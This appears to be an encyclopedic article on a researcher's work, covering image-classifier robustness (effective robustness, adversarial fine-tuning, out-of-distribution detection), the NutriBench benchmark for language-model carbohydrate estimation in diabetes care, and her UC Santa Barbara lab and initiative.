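The method also assumes that scrambling makes an image unrecognisable to people, which Qin and colleagues illustrated with examples but didn't test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this on people in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, with images shuffled in a six-by-six grid. Participants kept 76 per cent of their normal accuracy after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second, although they had only 16 broad categories to choose from. Qin and colleagues shuffled images in the same size of grid in the final stage of training, so some of their negative examples probably still showed a recognisable object.

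The same study casts some doubt on the idea that networks rely mainly on texture. A conventionally trained convolutional network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture, but only 28 per cent under the six-by-six shuffle. They concluded that the network depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A modern training recipe raised the figure for the shuffle to 62 per cent.

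Newer systems can still get a lot of information from local detail. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), classifiers trained on pictures whose squares had been shuffled correctly identified the image generator 92.49 per cent of the time, even when the squares were only 8 pixels wide.

### Comparing models with different training data

If more training data helps so much, it is hard to tell whether a new kind of model is more robust or was just trained on more data. This question was pressing for CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions and had done remarkably well on changed data. They can classify images by matching them to class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

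Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Qin was the last author. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, after her move to Santa Barbara, and lists her affiliation as "UCSB, Google Research". It lists Zhouxing Shi under UCLA and Beutel under OpenAI, with a note that both did the work while at Google. Ludwig Schmidt of the University of Washington was also a coauthor.

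Raw accuracy on changed data is a poor measure of robustness, because models that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). It is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on ordinary test data predicts:

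$$\text{effective robustness} = acc_{shifted} - \beta(acc_{ordinary})$$

The function $\beta$ comes from fitting a line to the results of many models, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. If models that score 75 per cent on ImageNet typically score 63 per cent on a shifted test, one of these models that scores 66 per cent on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

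The problem is that the result depends on which test pictures count as ordinary. A model trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, tends to do poorly on ImageNet because its training pictures were different. The line then predicts a low score on the shifted test, which the model easily beats. When Shi and colleagues used YFCC pictures as the reference instead, with the same models and shifted test, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

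To solve this, they used both references at once. They replaced the line with a plane that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its scores on two ordinary test sets, one for each source of training data. To fit the plane, they trained more than 100 models for each comparison, using different amounts and mixtures of the data. The table shows the average effective robustness, in percentage points, over four shifted test sets. LAION is a large collection of captioned images from the web.

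| Training data | ImageNet as the only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, in the comparison with LAION | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The apparent advantage of the caption-trained models almost disappeared. The plane also fitted far better, with the typical prediction error on ImageNet-R in the LAION comparison falling from 9.23 points to 1.32. Some differences remained among models that Shi and colleagues hadn't used for the fit. Ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION still beat the prediction on ImageNet-R by about 7.5 points, compared with almost 40 when the prediction used ImageNet accuracy alone.

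CLIP models still often recognise more drawings than ImageNet models do, but roughly as many as their scores on the two ordinary test sets predict. Web collections already contain drawings, so a "shifted" test may not be very new to these models, as Shi and colleagues acknowledged. Their method also requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep that data private.

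Later experiments support the emphasis on data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP models trained without drawings and other renditions were much worse at recognising them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that web collections also contain the kinds of blur and noise in corrupted ImageNet. Corrupted ImageNet was a fair test of Qin's earlier models, which were trained on curated photographs, but it is a much weaker test of models trained on web data.

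Li and colleagues built a replacement test from six deliberately strange distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. These distortions are less likely to have appeared in the training data, so some of the recent progress in robustness is probably real.

Data may not fully explain robustness either. Hesse and colleagues found that models trained on images and text handled changes of style better than other models trained on similarly large datasets. But their measure divides accuracy on the changed images by accuracy on ImageNet alone, so it has the weakness that Shi and colleagues identified. *CLIMP* (2026) provides a cleaner hint that design matters. On one of its five shifted test sets, a CLIP-style model with a different architecture beat a standard CLIP model trained on a dataset 167 times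 larger.

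## Faculty work at UC Santa Barbara

At UCSB, Qin continued her research on robustness and began working on ways to help people with diabetes work out how much insulin they need. On her website, she lists three themes for her lab: robustness in multimodal models (which combine different kinds of data, such as images and text), fairness in models that generate content, and AI for healthcare. She supervised one of her first four doctoral students jointly with her colleague Haewon Jeong.

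According to her CV, Qin taught Robustness in Machine Learning in winter 2023, her first term, and again that autumn, followed by a course on adversarial robustness in winter 2024. UC Santa Barbara's *AI at UCSB* also lists an undergraduate introduction to deep learning in spring 2024.

*A Pathway to Trustworthy Foundation Models*, a UC Santa Barbara newsletter article from 2023–24, describes the lab's plan to make foundation models more robust at every stage, from collecting data to training and testing. Foundation models are large models that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The lab also aimed to develop models that recommend insulin doses safely.

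### Keeping a model robust during fine-tuning

Developers often start with an image classifier that someone else has trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. They then fine-tune it by training it further on their own, usually smaller, dataset, for example to recognise dog breeds. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) asked what makes the resulting model resist attack. Qin was the last author, and the paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

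They used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly:

$$\min_{\hat\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, of at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel value, that causes the largest error $\mathcal{L}$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The outer part adjusts the trainable weights $\hat\theta$ to reduce that error on average. Here $\varepsilon$ was usually 8 steps on a scale of 255.

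Hua and colleagues compared six ways to fine-tune a network. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while linear probing changes only the final layer, which turns the features from the earlier layers into scores for each class. The other four add small modules or change a small share of the weights.

The starting model mattered a great deal. When it was an ordinary ImageNet model, none of the five lighter methods reached 20 per cent accuracy under attack on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, even with adversarial training. Linear probing stayed below 5 per cent. Starting from CLIP didn't help, although CLIP had learned from far more data. More data had helped models handle unfamiliar images in Qin's Google research, but it was no substitute for adversarial training here.

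The likely reason is that the lighter methods leave most of the network unchanged. If a tiny change to a cat photograph makes the network detect floppy ears, a new final layer receives that false information and cannot correct it. If the starting model has learned features that are hard to disturb, linear probing keeps them, while full fine-tuning may overwrite them.

Hua and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the same robust model with and without attacks. On Caltech256, the attacks used during fine-tuning accounted for 99 per cent of the final robustness with full fine-tuning, but only 13 per cent with linear probing, where most of the robustness came from the starting model.

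They combined the two approaches in a method called Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI). Developers normally give the new final layer random starting weights. RoLI first trains that layer alone on attacked images, then continues adversarial fine-tuning from the result. The table shows accuracy under attack, in per cent, for models that all started from a robust ImageNet model.

| Dataset | Linear probing only | Full fine-tuning, random final layer | Full fine-tuning with RoLI |
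|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| Caltech256 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 24.6 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.5 | 24.8 | 45.6 |

RoLI raised accuracy by an average of 3.88 percentage points on clean images and 2.44 points under attack across the four fine-tuning methods tested, but the gains were uneven. For full fine-tuning, about two-thirds of the average improvement under attack came from Stanford Dogs, where linear probing alone did almost as well as the complete method. Stanford Dogs images come from ImageNet, so the starting model probably already had suitable features. On the bird photographs, RoLI made the three lighter methods between 1.5 and 4.2 points less robust.

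Across 51 models, linear probing was more robust relative to full fine-tuning on the datasets where it was also relatively more accurate on clean images (correlation 0.90). A quick accuracy test on these images can therefore suggest to a developer whether the starting model's features suit the new task.

The inherited protection also weakens when changes exceed the 4-step maximum used to train the starting model. On Stanford Dogs, under a stronger set of attacks, linear probing scored 73.5 per cent when changes were limited to 4 steps, but 30.9 per cent when the limit was 8. Hua and colleagues reported a new state of the art, but the two earlier methods in their comparison used an older kind of network. Their own network beat both on average even with a random final layer, so some of the lead came from the network rather than RoLI.

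*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2023) presents a way to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. The detector measures how close an image's features lie to the boundaries between classes, adjusts for their distance from the average training image, and flags the closest images as unfamiliar. With a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, it missed 31.1 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 32.2 per cent for the best competing method, and added almost no computing time.

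### Estimating carbohydrates with NutriBench

People with type 1 diabetes have to match their insulin to the carbohydrates they eat. A common ratio is one unit of insulin for every 15 grams, though this varies by person. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood glucose, and too little leaves it high. Qin has type 1 diabetes and has given it as a reason for this research. In AJMC's *AI Reshaping Diabetes Care From Nutrition to Clinical Decisions* (2026), she describes how slow it is to look up each food and add up the carbohydrates.

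A language model could do this from a sentence describing the meal. *NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do it, using 11,857 meal descriptions based on dietary surveys in 11 countries, each labelled with the meal's carbohydrate, protein, fat and energy content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned the survey records into everyday sentences. One of the researchers then checked them and restored any missing foods or amounts.

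The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. It includes 5,532 American meals twice, once with amounts in grams and once in everyday measures such as cups. Only 793 descriptions come from the other ten countries. The checking also made the test easier than real use, where people often forget to mention a sauce or how much rice they ate.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate the carbohydrates in a lunch of a cup of water, a piece of thin-crust pepperoni pizza and a cup of low-sugar chocolate milk. When asked for only a total, it answered 36 grams. When asked to work step by step, it assigned 0 grams to the water, 30 to the pizza and 24 to the milk, for a total of 54. At one unit of insulin per 15 grams, the first answer implies 2.4 units and the second 3.6. When they gave it figures from a food database without asking for steps, it answered 28.39 grams, exactly the database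 figure for 100 grams of the pizza, so it seems to have left out the milk.

For another meal, a 230-gram serving of macaroni cheese containing 50.46 grams of carbohydrate, the GPT model's estimate was off by 20.84 grams. That error would change the insulin dose by about 1.4 units, when the correct dose is about 3.4. If the estimate was too high and each unit lowers the person's blood glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could lower it by about 70 mg/dL. Someone who would otherwise have finished at 120 could end at 50, below the study's safe range of 70 to 180.

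Hua and colleagues tested twelve language models, including versions of GPT-4o, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and one model specialised in medicine. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 7.5 grams, half a unit of insulin under the usual rule. GPT-4o working step by step did best, with 66.8 per cent correct and an average error of 8.6 grams. It declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 2, a smaller open model, on food data raised its accuracy from 45.6 to 61.7 per cent and cut its average error from 13.3 to 9.6 grams.

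Some errors were much larger than the averages. The researchers examined 100 of GPT-4o's estimates that were wrong by more than 50 grams, equivalent to over three units of insulin. In every case the model had identified the foods and done the arithmetic correctly but had used the wrong carbohydrate value for at least one food, so a user checking the sum would find nothing wrong. The average error ranged from 2.2 grams for Nigerian meals to 15.1 for Sri Lankan ones, partly because the Sri Lankan meals contained more carbohydrate. The sample included only 34 Sri Lankan meals, so this is weak evidence about Sri Lankan food in general.

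### Do the models match dietitians?

Three professional nutritionists estimated the carbohydrates in 72 of the American meals without looking anything up. They took 43 minutes on average, while GPT-4o-mini took two. In a follow-up, one nutritionist could use reference sources, as professionals often do. The table shows the percentage of estimates within 7.5 grams.

| Estimator | All meals | Amounts in grams | Everyday measures |
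|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritionist without references | 42 | 39 | 45 |
| Nutritionist with references | 60 | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 61 | 63 | 58 |

Going by the percentages, GPT-4o and the nutritionist with references each got 43 meals right. The nutritionist did better when the description gave weights, and GPT-4o did better when it had to judge the size of a cup or a slice. With one person and so few meals, either difference could be due to chance.

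Hua and colleagues also fed the estimates into a simulator from Tidepool, a diabetes software developer, that models how a patient's blood glucose responds to food and insulin. They ran 44,800 six-hour simulations with 20 virtual patients, 70 meals, four starting glucose levels, four sets of estimates and two ways of delivering insulin. Glucose was below the safe range for 4.2 per cent of the time, or about 15 minutes, with GPT-4o's estimates, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 per cent, or 24 to 32 minutes, with the nutritionists' estimates. Time within the safe range differed less, at 70 per cent for GPT-4o and 66 to 67 per cent for the nutritionists.

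This result favours GPT-4o, but the comparison appears to use the nutritionists' estimates from memory. The researchers also reported no simulations with the true carbohydrate values, so it is unclear how close GPT-4o came to the best possible result. A quarter of the simulations started with glucose already too high, at 200 mg/dL, so some of the time outside the safe range was not caused by the estimates.

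Descriptions of the findings vary. The paper and an AMIA webinar abstract call the models' estimates comparable to those of professionals. On the project's website, Hua and colleagues call them more accurate. The Endocrine Society's *AI for Diabetes Treatment*, a summary of one of Qin's talks, refers to "superior accuracy". "Comparable" fits the evidence best, at least for professionals who can look things up. The webinar abstract and AJMC also refer to dietitians, whereas the paper calls the participants nutritionists.

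Independent evidence is limited. *Nutri-ATLAS* (2026) tested seven compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and reports average carbohydrate errors of 17 to 85 grams, roughly two to ten times GPT-4o's error on NutriBench. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that not every model used in a nutrition app would do as well as GPT-4o. These figures don't compare the models with dietitians, so the claim that AI matches dietitians still depends mainly on the 72 meals in Qin's study.

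### From a benchmark to a tool

The lab began offering carbohydrate estimates by text message and WhatsApp in March 2025. The next month, it released a second version of NutriBench covering 24 countries. By the time Qin spoke at the American Diabetes Association's meeting in June 2026, the dataset had grown to more than 15,000 meals, according to AJMC. The estimation tool could also connect to Apple Health.

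Qin told the meeting that the model now gives a confidence score with each estimate, which she called essential for using it safely in insulin dosing. A user could look up a food when the score is low, which could help with the hidden errors described above. But that works only if the scores are well calibrated, the problem Qin had studied at Google. AJMC gives no figures for how closely the scores match the actual errors.

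Two papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *From Critic to Confidence* uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, to produce numerical predictions with confidence estimates. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* is about fine-tuning a model without making it lose earlier abilities. Its NutriBench instructions require the model to note when a description gives no amount and to explain that its estimate relies on an assumption. This is closer to ordinary use than the original test, in which the researchers had filled in the missing amounts.

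Qin's diabetes research also covers exercise, which can cause low blood glucose during and after activity. The Endocrine Society's summary describes plans to tailor insulin settings to different activities and to add the lab's models to automated insulin delivery systems, which adjust a pump using glucose sensor readings. AMIA's biography of Qin says her diabetes work is "currently undergoing FDA clearance", the US process for allowing certain medical devices onto the market. The biography doesn't identify the product, and AJMC's June 2026 report doesn't mention clearance.

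### REAL AI

Qin directs the REAL AI initiative with Jeong and Nina Miolane, who are also assistant professors at UCSB. In 2024, REAL stood for reliable, ethical, accessible and long-shot. "Ethical" covered bias, privacy and accountability, and "accessible" included public education and easy-to-use tools. By August 2025, the initiative had been renamed REAL AI for Science, and REAL stood for reliable, efficient and aligned.

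Here, "aligned" means that researchers design the AI together with scientists and their experiments, so that its discoveries are useful and trustworthy. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. The meaning of "reliable" also changed, from performing consistently with few errors in 2024 to being grounded in mathematics and known scientific laws in 2025. The later description no longer lists ethics or public access among its main aims, though this doesn't show that the directors stopped working on them.

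The new focus is science with limited data. In UC Santa Barbara's *AI in Action* (2026), Miolane says brain researchers have at most thousands of images for a given condition, while current methods would probably need billions. REAL AI's *Our Vision* divides the problem among the directors. Miolane works on models that use the geometry of the data, Jeong on generative AI, which can produce synthetic examples, and Qin on multimodal AI. Qin's part would combine brain images with medical records and patient notes so a model could learn more from each patient.

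### Public statements on safety

In her public statements, Qin treats safety mainly as a matter of reliability. In UC Santa Barbara's 2023 article on new faculty, she says her main aim is to make models more robust "when they encounter unexpected scenarios". The newsletter article on her lab calls adversarial attacks a great security risk because people may not notice them. It also warns about overconfident models and says mistakes in insulin recommendations could be life-threatening.

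The AMIA biography says her doctoral research improved "AI robustness and safety", and the Endocrine Society's summary says she moved from AI safety research to diabetes care. Both descriptions fit her work on attacks and defences, but neither includes a position on catastrophic risk, regulation or the pace of AI development.
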